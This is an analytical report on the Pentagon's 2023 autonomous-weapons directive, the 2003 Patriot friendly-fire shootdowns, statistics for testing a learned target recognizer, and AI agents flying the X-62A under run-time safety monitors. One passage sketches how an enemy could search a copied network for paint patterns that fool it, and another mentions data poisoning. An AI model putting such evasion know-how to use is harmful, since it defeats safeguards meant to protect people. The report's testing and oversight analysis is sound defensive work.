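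The munition would instead be semi-autonomous, and exempt from review, if it could attack only one particular radar that an operator had already located. But if it also had a mode that searched for targets by type, it would need review even if nobody planned to use that mode often, because the exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode. Scharre names the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defense systems as weapons whose modes have different levels of autonomy.

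A gun on a crewed warship that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor watches and can stop it, is exempt from senior review. The gun is autonomous because it selects its own targets, but it qualifies for the exemption because an operator supervises it, its targets are objects, and a missile seconds away is a time-critical attack. The 2023 rules would still exempt the gun if the Navy moved it to an uncrewed vessel and kept a remote supervisor, whereas the 2012 rules would have required senior approval. Under either version, the gun would need review if engineers added a mode that fired at people trying to board the ship.

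The homing drone is exempt because its operator chooses what it attacks. The operator picks out a truck on a screen, and the drone follows that truck and hits it, even if the radio link drops on the way. If the drone could pick a different truck after losing the first one, it would be an autonomous weapon and would need both approvals.

The exemptions, like the definitions, do not depend on how a weapon recognizes its targets. The base-defense gun would be exempt even if it used a neural network, as long as a soldier supervised it, because it protects people on a base from drones that leave little time to react. The radar hunter would need two rounds of approval even if it followed a short list of rules that any tester could read. The difference makes sense as a ranking of danger, since a supervised gun that stays on its base can probably do less harm than a munition roaming enemy territory.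 But the directive does not use the predictability of a weapon's behavior to decide whether it needs senior review.

### New software for the radar hunter

Suppose the officials approve the radar hunter, the Air Force fields it, and the engineers then begin to change it. The first version recognizes radars by comparing their signals with a stored list of pulse patterns.

A weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, intended operating environments, targets, or expected enemy countermeasures make it "substantially" different from the approved version and put it outside the scope of that approval. Officials must approve the new version before development and again before fielding. Scharre considers this rule a particularly consequential addition.

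Correcting a battery gauge wouldn't require review, but adding a second type of radar to the target list almost certainly would, as would moving the weapon from an empty desert to a coast crowded with civilian ships.

If the engineers replace the stored list with a neural network trained on recorded signals, but the type of radar and the area stay the same, the change is probably still substantial, because nobody can any longer look up which signals will trigger an attack. But this also depends on how the officials described the weapon they approved. If their approval mentioned the stored list, it doesn't cover the network. If they approved "a munition that attacks this type of radar", the Air Force could argue that the network is still covered.

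Deciding whether a new review is needed gets harder if the engineers retrain the network every month on new recordings. The directive does not say whether changing the network's internal numbers counts as changing the algorithm. Section 3 would still require testing, but each monthly version might differ too little from the last one to need review, and after two years the network could behave very differently from the one the officials approved. Each new version should be compared with the approved version, not last month's, and a fair reading of the text supports this.

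An enemy can also cause trouble without any change to the munition, for example by placing decoy transmitters next to hospitals. Expected countermeasures are on the list of five, but the rule applies to "modified versions" and variants of a weapon, so it wouldn't cover this case. The monitoring that Section 3 requires should detect the problem and lead to more testing, but it wouldn't automatically send the radar hunter back to the senior officials.

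Requiring a full review for every update would be burdensome. In *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, Horowitz called getting so many senior people to approve a weapon "a huge bureaucratic lift". Before fielding, the officials have to verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior, but a big enough correction has to go back to the same officials for review. They could avoid this by approving a range of future updates in advance, along with the tests each update would have to pass. The directive neither forbids nor mentions such an approval.

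### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that need or put a time limit on the waiver. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive also allowed a waiver, but on different terms.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The three approving officials, joined by "and" | Any of four officials, joined by "or" |
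| Who decides | The Deputy Secretary | The Deputy Secretary |
| Grounds | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| What the waiver removes | The senior review, except the legal review | The senior review, including its check on the legal review |
| What remains | Testing and the legal review | Testing, and the services' separate duty to carry out legal reviews |

The change from "and" to "or" means that, in theory, one official can request a waiver even if the others would object. The Deputy Secretary could still consult the others, but the directive doesn't require it. The change to the legal review matters less than it seems because a separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, requires the services to have lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

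The waiver also does not affect Section 3. A service that got a waiver for the radar hunter would still have to test and monitor it, and the general policy that weapons must keep to limits of time and area would still apply. But senior officials outside the service would no longer have to look at the results. The specific check on risks to non-targets would also no longer be required, because it appears only in the part of the directive that the Deputy Secretary can waive.

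This matters most for cheap weapons outside DOT&E's oversight, because a waiver would leave the service to judge its own tests during an emergency, when the pressure to accept a weak result is greatest. There is a case for some such power, since a commander might reasonably prefer a partly tested defense to none if an enemy were sinking ships with a new kind of drone. But a defensive weapon of that kind would often be exempt anyway, so the waiver is likely to matter mainly for weapons that attack.

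Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice has to give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and it has to be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The same duty applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, find that the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, or give updates on a waiver that has no end date. They recommend requiring both.

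### A clarification, a green light or a missed chance

Pentagon officials presented the 2023 version as a clarification. Horowitz told reporters on the day of its release that it was "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. A year later, at the CSIS event, he called it "mostly a good governance move" that dealt with two misunderstandings. Some people outside the department thought the Pentagon might be "building killer robots in the basement", and some inside thought the directive banned autonomous weapons.

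Others had noticed the same confusion. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, noted in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. Kahn (2023) writes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that some department leaders had treated the review as a barrier to developing such weapons at all. She also faults Human Rights Watch for calling the 2012 directive a moratorium.

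Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, agreed that the new text was clearer. He told Breaking Defense that it was meant to give "a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know what criteria they had to satisfy. Scharre made a similar point in neutral terms, describing the update as "putting in place the mechanics" of a review that the 2012 text had required but not explained.

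These accounts are compatible. If people in the Pentagon had been holding back because they believed in a ban that didn't exist, explaining the rules would speed up development without changing them. People who thought the mistaken caution was useful might not welcome that. But some of the rules did change. "Clarification" describes the approvals well, but it fits the exemptions rather badly because they grew. The larger exemptions and a waiver that was easier to request made the directive looser, while the new review for modified weapons and the longer checklists made it stricter.

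Human Rights Watch, which wrote its review with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, credited the directive with some improvements, such as the limit on geographic area. But it called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of these weapons. It objected that the directive bans no autonomous weapons outright, even those that target people, and that officials can waive the reviews. It also wanted the Pentagon to carry out its reviews openly. Much like Klare, the clinic said the directive could make development easier instead of controlling it.

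The group also feared that the new definition of "unintended engagement" covers attacks on the wrong target but not other unintended harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure. This objection is weaker, because both versions of the definition include unacceptable collateral damage, which covers much of that harm. The group's complaint about accountability is harder to answer, because the directive requires senior officials' approval for a weapon but does not require them to explain the decision to anyone outside the department.

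### What a signature adds to a test

If the radar hunter flies 200 test missions, all of them over desert, and never attacks a civilian radar, that record is evidence only for conditions like those of the tests, as with the base-defense gun. Approval by three officials doesn't change that. The officials know no more than the testers about how the munition will behave on a crowded coast, and they may know less, because they will probably be reading a summary.

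The officials can still respond to gaps in the tests by refusing approval, asking for flights near a coast, or approving the munition for deserts only. The last option may be their most useful power. Commanders have to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval, so a written limit would bind them, and a version built for the coast would clearly need a new review. But the directive doesn't require officials to set such limits. If they approved the munition "for use against enemy air defenses", the approval itself wouldn't keep commanders from using it near a coast, where it hadn't been tested.

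Requiring approval is most useful before development, when the test plan is easy to change. The officials could insist on coastal flights at that stage, before the Air Force had built anything it wanted to defend. Just before fielding, the same demand might delay the weapon by months and start an argument with a commander who is waiting for it.

A signature also identifies who accepted the risk. Officials who know their approval is on file have a reason to read carefully, and they don't work for the service that wants the weapon. At the CSIS event, Horowitz argued that the Pentagon has its own reasons to be strict, since an unpredictable weapon is not useful to it. His argument is fair in general but weaker in a crisis, when a commander may prefer an unreliable weapon now to a reliable one next year.

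Requiring signatures also has limits as a way to hold officials accountable. Three people approve a file that a working group assembled, and each may assume that someone else checked the difficult part. An under secretary may have left office long before the weapon fails, and the directive sets no penalty for a bad approval. The duty to follow the law of war in a particular attack falls on the people who authorize the weapon's use, direct it or operate it, rather than on the officials who approved the weapon. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether a commander who approved a strike would answer for targets that a drone swarm later chose by itself. If the radar hunter destroyed a hospital's weather radar, the senior officials could say that they hadn't ordered the attack, and the commander could say that those officials had approved the munition.

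The file may be more useful than the names on it. If it contains the test plan, the results and a list of untested conditions, investigators could compare that list with what happened at the hospital and find out whether the officials knew about the danger when they signed.

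## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Both shootdowns were unintended engagements as the directive defines the term. The Pentagon had no directive on autonomous weapons at the time, but British and American investigators published enough detail to compare the causes with the 2023 rules.

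Patriot is a ground-based system, made by Raytheon, for shooting down missiles and aircraft. A battery has a radar, a control station and launchers, and a battalion headquarters oversees several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic mode. Crews used that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to manage each step.

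In 2003 Patriot's main role was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success.

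### The Tornado

A British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March when a Patriot missile hit it during its descent, at about 18,000 feet. Official reports give the date as 22 March because they use Greenwich time. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names the dead as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

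According to the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defense, as its rules of engagement allowed.

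Patriot needed human approval for each engagement that night, and the operator accepted the system's wrong classification and approved the shot, according to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016). The British board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was changing. US Central Command found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

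### The F/A-18

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, was flying an F/A-18C back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In his last email home, White had said that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. Days before White's flight, a US F-16 pilot had fired at a Patriot battery, believing that its radar had targeted the jet.

Near Karbala, two Patriot batteries mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it within seconds of each other, according to Central Command's findings in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The matching reports made the operators and their command center more confident, and the center ordered two launches.

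Hawley gives a different account, in which commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, which investigators later blamed on radar interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused a launch. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker found White's jet instead.

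The two accounts may be compatible. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024), a political scientist, describes how Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks", the paths of nonexistent missiles. If that happened, both batteries had detected White's plane and reported it as a missile. This is only a reconstruction, and Scharre wrote that Army investigators still did not know why the interceptor hit the jet. But Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, supports Hawley on one point. It describes the command center ordering a battery "to launch status" and violating proper procedures.

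White's father told reporters that his son saw the launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, but Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### What the 2023 rules would have caught

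The Tornado matched the description of an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's software. Programmers had based that description on the many anti-radiation missiles found worldwide, and the British board concluded that it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The software would probably have passed verification, because it was applying the criteria it had been given. Validation would have been more likely to reveal the fault, since a realistic test near an air base would include friendly jets descending toward the radar.

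Operational testing had identified the risk that the Patriot system would confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor covered it in operators' training, according to Scharre, whom Ding cites. Section 3 of the directive would therefore have required a test whose result the Army already had. The services' duty to design weapons that minimize failures is closer to what was missing, but a service could still have argued that the risk was at an "acceptable" level.

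The lack of an identification signal had several causes. The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could check the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" across the force, including in many training exercises. It was puzzled that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

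Under the 2023 rules, testers should include a friendly aircraft that doesn't reply to the weapon's identification signal, because the directive's glossary lists malfunctions as a cause of failure. Such a test would expose a weapon that treats a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile. It would not fix a faulty transponder, which is outside the weapon and belongs to another service or, in this case, another country.

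The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. It therefore reached battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighboring battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace. The British board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery was working alone. The board thought a crew with the full picture would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. The Defense Science Board also found weaknesses in the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships.

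The directive's most useful clause here requires commanders to use a weapon in a way consistent with its testing. If the Army had tested Patriot only with working links, that clause would weigh against deploying a battery without them. It might not have stopped a commander who had to protect troops from missiles that night. The directive also does not require the services to connect their air-defense networks.

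The directive's rules on training and controls are the most relevant to the 2003 failures. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. According to Hawley, the Army's board criticized "rote drills". The 2023 directive requires training that teaches operators and commanders a weapon's limits, and controls that clearly indicate which actions the system will perform by itself. Patriot would probably not have met those two requirements in 2003.

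The F/A-18 case also suits the directive's idea of operating states. The arrangement after the Tornado shootdown comes down to four combinations:

| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Launchers on standby** | No shot | No shot |
| **Launchers ready, missile on the screen** | Fires if the operator approves | Fires unless the operator stops it |

The right-hand column shows that "ready" is in effect an order to fire. A tester with this table would want to know whether every tactical director understood that. But commanders had improvised the standby arrangement in the ten days between the shootdowns, apparently without changing the software. The retesting rules in Section 3 cover changes "to the system" and may not cover a new way of using the same system.

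### Forty-one thousand flights

The Defense Science Board blamed Patriot's software, displays and operating rules, which suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. Crews there faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board's public summary doesn't list testing among the shortfalls, but tests in similarly crowded airspace should have revealed the mismatch.

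Ghost tracks are a good example of the emergent behavior that Section 3 requires testers to analyze. One battery tested alone could not have produced them in the way Ding describes. Two batteries and one aircraft might have been enough, so testers following that requirement would probably have found the problem if they had put several radars close together.

Rare errors are harder to find. The board estimated that the 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, it will make an average of two mistakes in two million. By the same arithmetic as for the base-defense gun, testers would need about three million trials without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below one in a million. They could not fly that many. They could simulate them, but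 the results would depend on how realistic the simulator was.

Relying on the number of trials is also a poor way to find an error like the one that killed the Tornado's crew. The Tornado met fixed criteria, and another aircraft with the same fault on the same descent would probably have met them too. Testers could have found the problem in a few trials by looking for friendly flights that would meet the criteria. The board also recommended protection that doesn't depend on Patriot's accuracy, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

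### Exempt from senior review

Patriot doesn't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons because it has an automatic mode. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot among the long-fielded systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. But Patriot appears to qualify for the exemption for supervised weapons that defend staffed bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, because an operator can intervene, its targets are equipment, and ballistic missiles leave little time to respond.

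Patriot doesn't fit the exemption perfectly. The exemption covers "local defense", while the coalition wanted Patriot to protect large areas. The batteries that shot down White's jet were defending an infantry division as it drove north, which doesn't fit "static defense of installations" well, though the exemption also covers crewed vehicles. A strict reviewer could object to either use. But in both shootdowns the operators thought they were stopping an incoming missile, which is the kind of use the exemption is meant for. The exemption depends on what a weapon is intended to attack, and nobody intended to attack these aircraft.

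If Patriot is exempt, Section 3 still applies in full, and DOT&E could evaluate the tests. But before fielding, no senior official outside the Army would have to confirm that the problems found in earlier tests had been fixed.

A weapon exempt from senior review would also skip two more specific checks. Before fielding, reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior, which would have helped with the overly broad missile criteria. Section 3 has a similar rule, but only for systems that use AI, so neither rule would apply to an exempt conventional weapon. Reviewers also check that someone is monitoring changes in how troops use a weapon, such as the standby arrangement, but Section 3's monitoring clause doesn't mention use.

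There is a good argument for the exemption, because someone who has to approve every shot can't keep up with a large missile attack. Even Hawley, who is critical of Patriot's record, accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. But the exemption also assumes that supervision makes up for the missing review, and this assumption is weak. Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to reliably supervise a complex automated system, and calls Patriot with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Under the directive's definition, a weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design lets operators intervene in time, regardless of whether the crew is actually able to.

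More human control, which the Defense Science Board recommended, would not prevent every such shootdown. An operator approved the shot that destroyed the Tornado. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18F after mistaking it for a threat, and investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. A better condition for the exemption would be a test that requires ordinary crews to recognize false targets and hold fire in the time they would really have.

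### A programmed weapon

People wrote the criteria that Patriot used in 2003 to identify anti-radiation missiles; the system did not learn them from data. The British board could read these criteria and conclude that they were too broad. The cases therefore test the directive on the kind of failure it was best equipped for, in which testers can inspect the rule, reproduce the error and check the correction.

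Even for this kind of failure, the evidence since 2003 is mixed. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems in both the system and the training. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had tightened oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system, but that tests of Patriot software upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not go as expected. By then, the 2012 directive, which already required realistic testing and analysis of emergent behavior, had been in force for more than four years. The tests were still finding problems, which is their purpose under the directive, but the Army had not yet fixed the causes.

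## Testing a learned system: target recognition and the X-62A aircraft

Unlike Patriot, a learned weapon has no written criteria for investigators to read, so its testers have to rely more heavily on trials. Simple arithmetic limits how much they can learn from those trials.

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition that recognizes armored vehicles by itself. Engineers train a neural network on several hundred thousand labeled pictures of tanks, troop carriers, trucks, buses and cars, and the munition attacks whatever the network labels as armored. The network can miss a tank, which wastes a flight, or mistake a bus for a tank, which causes an unintended engagement. Only trials with buses and other non-targets can reveal the second, more dangerous error. If testers present 250 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles and the network gets all 300 right, only 50 of the trials test the risk to civilians.

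### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the chance that the network mistakes a civilian vehicle for an armored one in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a 1-in-20 fluke, so they set this expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

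For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves a rule that is easy to remember:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 error-free trials, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, the same bound as for the base-defense gun. To put the error rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 error-free trials. The 95 percent confidence means that if the true error rate were above the bound, an error-free record would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

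Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on how many vehicles the munition flies over. If it examines 1,000 civilian vehicles on a mission, a 1 percent error rate means about ten mistakes, any one of which could lead it to hit a bus. But 30,000 live trials are hard to arrange. At ten minutes per pass over a test range, they would take 5,000 hours, or 625 eight-hour days. Testing on stored pictures is much easier, but it tests only the network, not the camera, steering or dive.

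The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one bus count as far fewer than 300 trials, because a network that gets the first frame right will probably get the next one right too. If testers film 30 buses and use ten frames of each, they have closer to 30 trials, which support a bound of only about 10 percent.

One error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers need roughly 475 trials, rather than 300, to support a bound of 1 percent. If engineers retrain the network to correct the error, testers can't continue the same count, because the retrained network is a different one.

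### Fog, new versions and an enemy who searches

As with the base-defense gun, the bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the 300 clean trials with civilian vehicles break down like this:

| Conditions | Clean trials | Highest error rate the trials leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 240 | 1.2% |
| Dusk | 45 | 6.4% |
| Fog | 15 | 18% |
| Snow | 0 | 100% |
| **All together** | **300** | **1.0%** |

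The bottom row is correct for a war in which four-fifths of the flying takes place in clear daylight. For an army fighting through a foggy autumn, the trials support a bound of 18 percent, and for one fighting in snow they provide no evidence. These figures don't predict the network's actual error rate, since it might do very well in fog. How much the error rate rises depends on the network and the fog, and only more trials in fog can measure it.

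There are far too many combinations of light, rain, dust and distance for testers to run 300 trials in each. DOT&E's manual for testing AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), lists combinatorial testing as one way to deal with this. Testers choose trials so that every pair of settings, such as fog with a low sun, occurs together at least once. For ten factors with four settings each, this may take only a few dozen trials. The method is good for finding faults but does little to establish an error rate, because 30 trials without a failure are still consistent with an error rate of nearly 10 percent.

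A clean record also applies only to the version of the network that was tested. If engineers retrain the network every month, testers need 3,600 clean trials a year to keep supporting a 1 percent bound, and 360,000 a year to support 1 in 10,000. Engineers may also have to compress the network to fit the munition's small computer, and DOT&E wants testers to consider the effects of that change. All this testing makes it harder to reprogram the system rapidly, as the directive requires.

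If testers reuse the same pictures, engineers can learn which ones the network got wrong and train on them. The next version will then pass without being any better on other pictures. DOT&E's manual requires a hidden test set, which is a better safeguard, and testers are supposed to enlarge it over time.

The manual also names differential testing, which takes less work as a check on new versions. Engineers run the old and new networks on 100,000 stored pictures and look only at those where the answers differ. If 400 differ, people can examine them all in a day or so. This shows what the retraining changed on the stored pictures, but it misses any mistake that both versions make.

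An enemy can choose the conditions, whereas the calculation assumes that they arise by chance. Suppose the network recognizes tanks under every paint pattern except 1 in 10,000. Testers who try 300 random patterns have a 3 percent chance of finding one that the network fails on. But an enemy who captures a munition and copies its network can keep trying patterns on a computer until one works, which will take about 10,000 attempts on average, and then paint every tank with it. The munition would then miss nearly every tank instead of 1 in 10,000. Software that adjusts each pattern according to the network's confidence score would probably find a weakness much sooner.

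Such tricks are harder to use in the field than on a computer, because the paint has to work from many angles and distances and under a layer of mud. Testers can also search for weak points before the enemy does. DOT&E requires survivability and lethality tests of AI-enabled systems to include "evasion" (inputs designed to fool the AI) and data poisoning (tampering with the data that developers use). But the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to a search. If testers look for a month and find no weak point, that is encouraging, but they can't calculate from it how likely a more skilled or patient enemy is to find one.

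### Learned agents at the controls of the X-62A

The US Air Force has flown learned software in a real fighter since December 2022, at first to steer the aircraft rather than to recognize targets. The aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it for its Air Combat Evolution program. The program's AI agents, which are software that chooses its own actions, moved from simulated F-16s to a real one in less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

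The U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 test flights that the X-62A made from 1 to 16 December 2022 with agents from two programs. DARPA's agents practiced dogfighting against simulated opponents, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fought a simulated adversary at longer range. Crews could switch from one program's software to the other's in minutes.

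Developers had trained the DARPA agents in simulators by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for good moves. The agents consistently beat human pilots there, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, but the early simulations had no rule against maneuvers that would overload the jet's structure. Developers added one before the agents flew a real aircraft. This gap between training and reality was easy to notice because fighter engineers know that jets have structural limits. A recognizer that has never been trained on a school bus in snow has the same kind of gap, but nobody may think to look for it.

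The DARPA program made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), though Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 21 flights before the dogfights began. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during testing, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), an Air Force release. In September 2023 the X-62A dogfought a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

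The X-62A flights are weak evidence about an error rate. Even if all 21 had tested the same software, 21 flights without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of about 14 percent per flight, and the team changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight on average. The flights do support the claim that engineers could put new learned software into a fighter, fly it, fix it and fly it again without losing an aircraft. *Autonomy for the World*, from Shield AI, which supplied an agent, describes engineers refining the software from one sortie to the next. After flights, the engineers asked the test pilots whether they could anticipate the agent's decisions, an ability that matters as much for a weapon's operator as for a pilot.

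Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's program manager, told reporters that asking who won the dogfights "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing (Breaking Defense, 2024).

The conditions were also much easier than war. In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot noted that the X-62A flew only air-to-air missions, without real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. In the 2023 dogfights, people locked on to the targets while the AI flew the plane.

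The Air Force filled part of the sensor gap in April 2026 with a test program called HAVE HEAT, in which an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor pod to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights. An Air Force spokesman said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that this time the AI locked on to the targets itself.

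This is closer to the armored-vehicle problem, but still not very close. Lockheed Martin reported successful intercepts but not the number of attempts. Even if the agent never failed, 27 trials could not rule out a failure rate of about 11 percent. More importantly, the company described only one type of target and mentioned no decoys, airliners or friendly jets. The tests therefore show that an agent can find and follow an aircraft using a real sensor, but not how often it would pick the wrong target.

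In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, and that a pilot aboard could take back control using a switch. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the program manager, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

All of these aircraft were flying tests and experiments, which do not count as fielding under the directive. The flights therefore provide little evidence of how well the senior reviews work. They are more informative about a safety method that a program could also use for a weapon.

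### Run-time assurance

Engineers were willing to let unproven software fly a fighter because another system could disconnect it. The X-62A's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. When the aircraft gets close to one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the plane and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the school had not changed this system when it installed machine learning. He said no AI flight was riskier than a normal F-16 flight, even with "these completely unproven robots" in control.

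This arrangement is an example of *run-time assurance*. A simple system, which engineers can check thoroughly, supervises a complex one that they can't, and takes over when the complex one approaches a limit. Testers then have to show only that the supervisor will always stop the learned agent before it flies into the ground.

The safety trips also sped up the work, according to an official from the Air Force Research Laboratory's program, by letting the team update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. Kohler reported that the pilots never used their own switch during the dogfights, but not how often the safety trips activated. That number would have been a useful measure of how often the agents strayed.

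Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on the X-62A. Instead of disconnecting the pilot at a limit, their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn. It keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now, and it works out the smallest safety margin, *h*, along the predicted path. The backup's share of control is

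λ = e^(−β*h*)

for any positive margin, and 100 percent once the margin is gone. The pilot keeps the rest. β is a constant that the engineers choose. If they measure the margin in seconds and set β at 0.5, the backup has less than 1 percent of the control with ten seconds to spare, 37 percent with two seconds, and all of it at zero.

The prediction matters because an aircraft can be inside its permitted area but already unable to avoid leaving it. An F-16 flying at 200 meters per second and banking at 60 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 2.4 kilometers. If it is heading straight for a boundary, it has to start turning at least 2.4 kilometers away, about 12 seconds before it would cross, so a supervisor that waited until the aircraft reached the boundary would act too late.

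Over five flights in September 2024, the system completed 14 tests in which it had to enforce altitude limits, boundaries on the ground, acceleration limits, and combinations of these. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system kept the jet between them. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick, commanding much more than the 4 g limit, and the measured acceleration exceeded the limit by only fractions of a g.

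The small overshoot occurred despite a mathematical proof by Singletary and colleagues that the aircraft will stay within its limits. The proof treats the aircraft as a single point of mass in still air and assumes that the commands under supervision don't jump when the aircraft's position or speed changes very slightly. A human pilot, not an AI agent, gave the commands in all 14 tests. A pilot who is trying to break the rules is a reasonable stand-in for an erratic agent, but an agent that chose from a fixed menu of maneuvers could violate the proof's assumption about commands.

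A designer of the armored-vehicle munition could use the same idea to enforce an area, a time limit or a ban on attacks after the data link fails. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026, in a separate program, the Air Force tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users have set.

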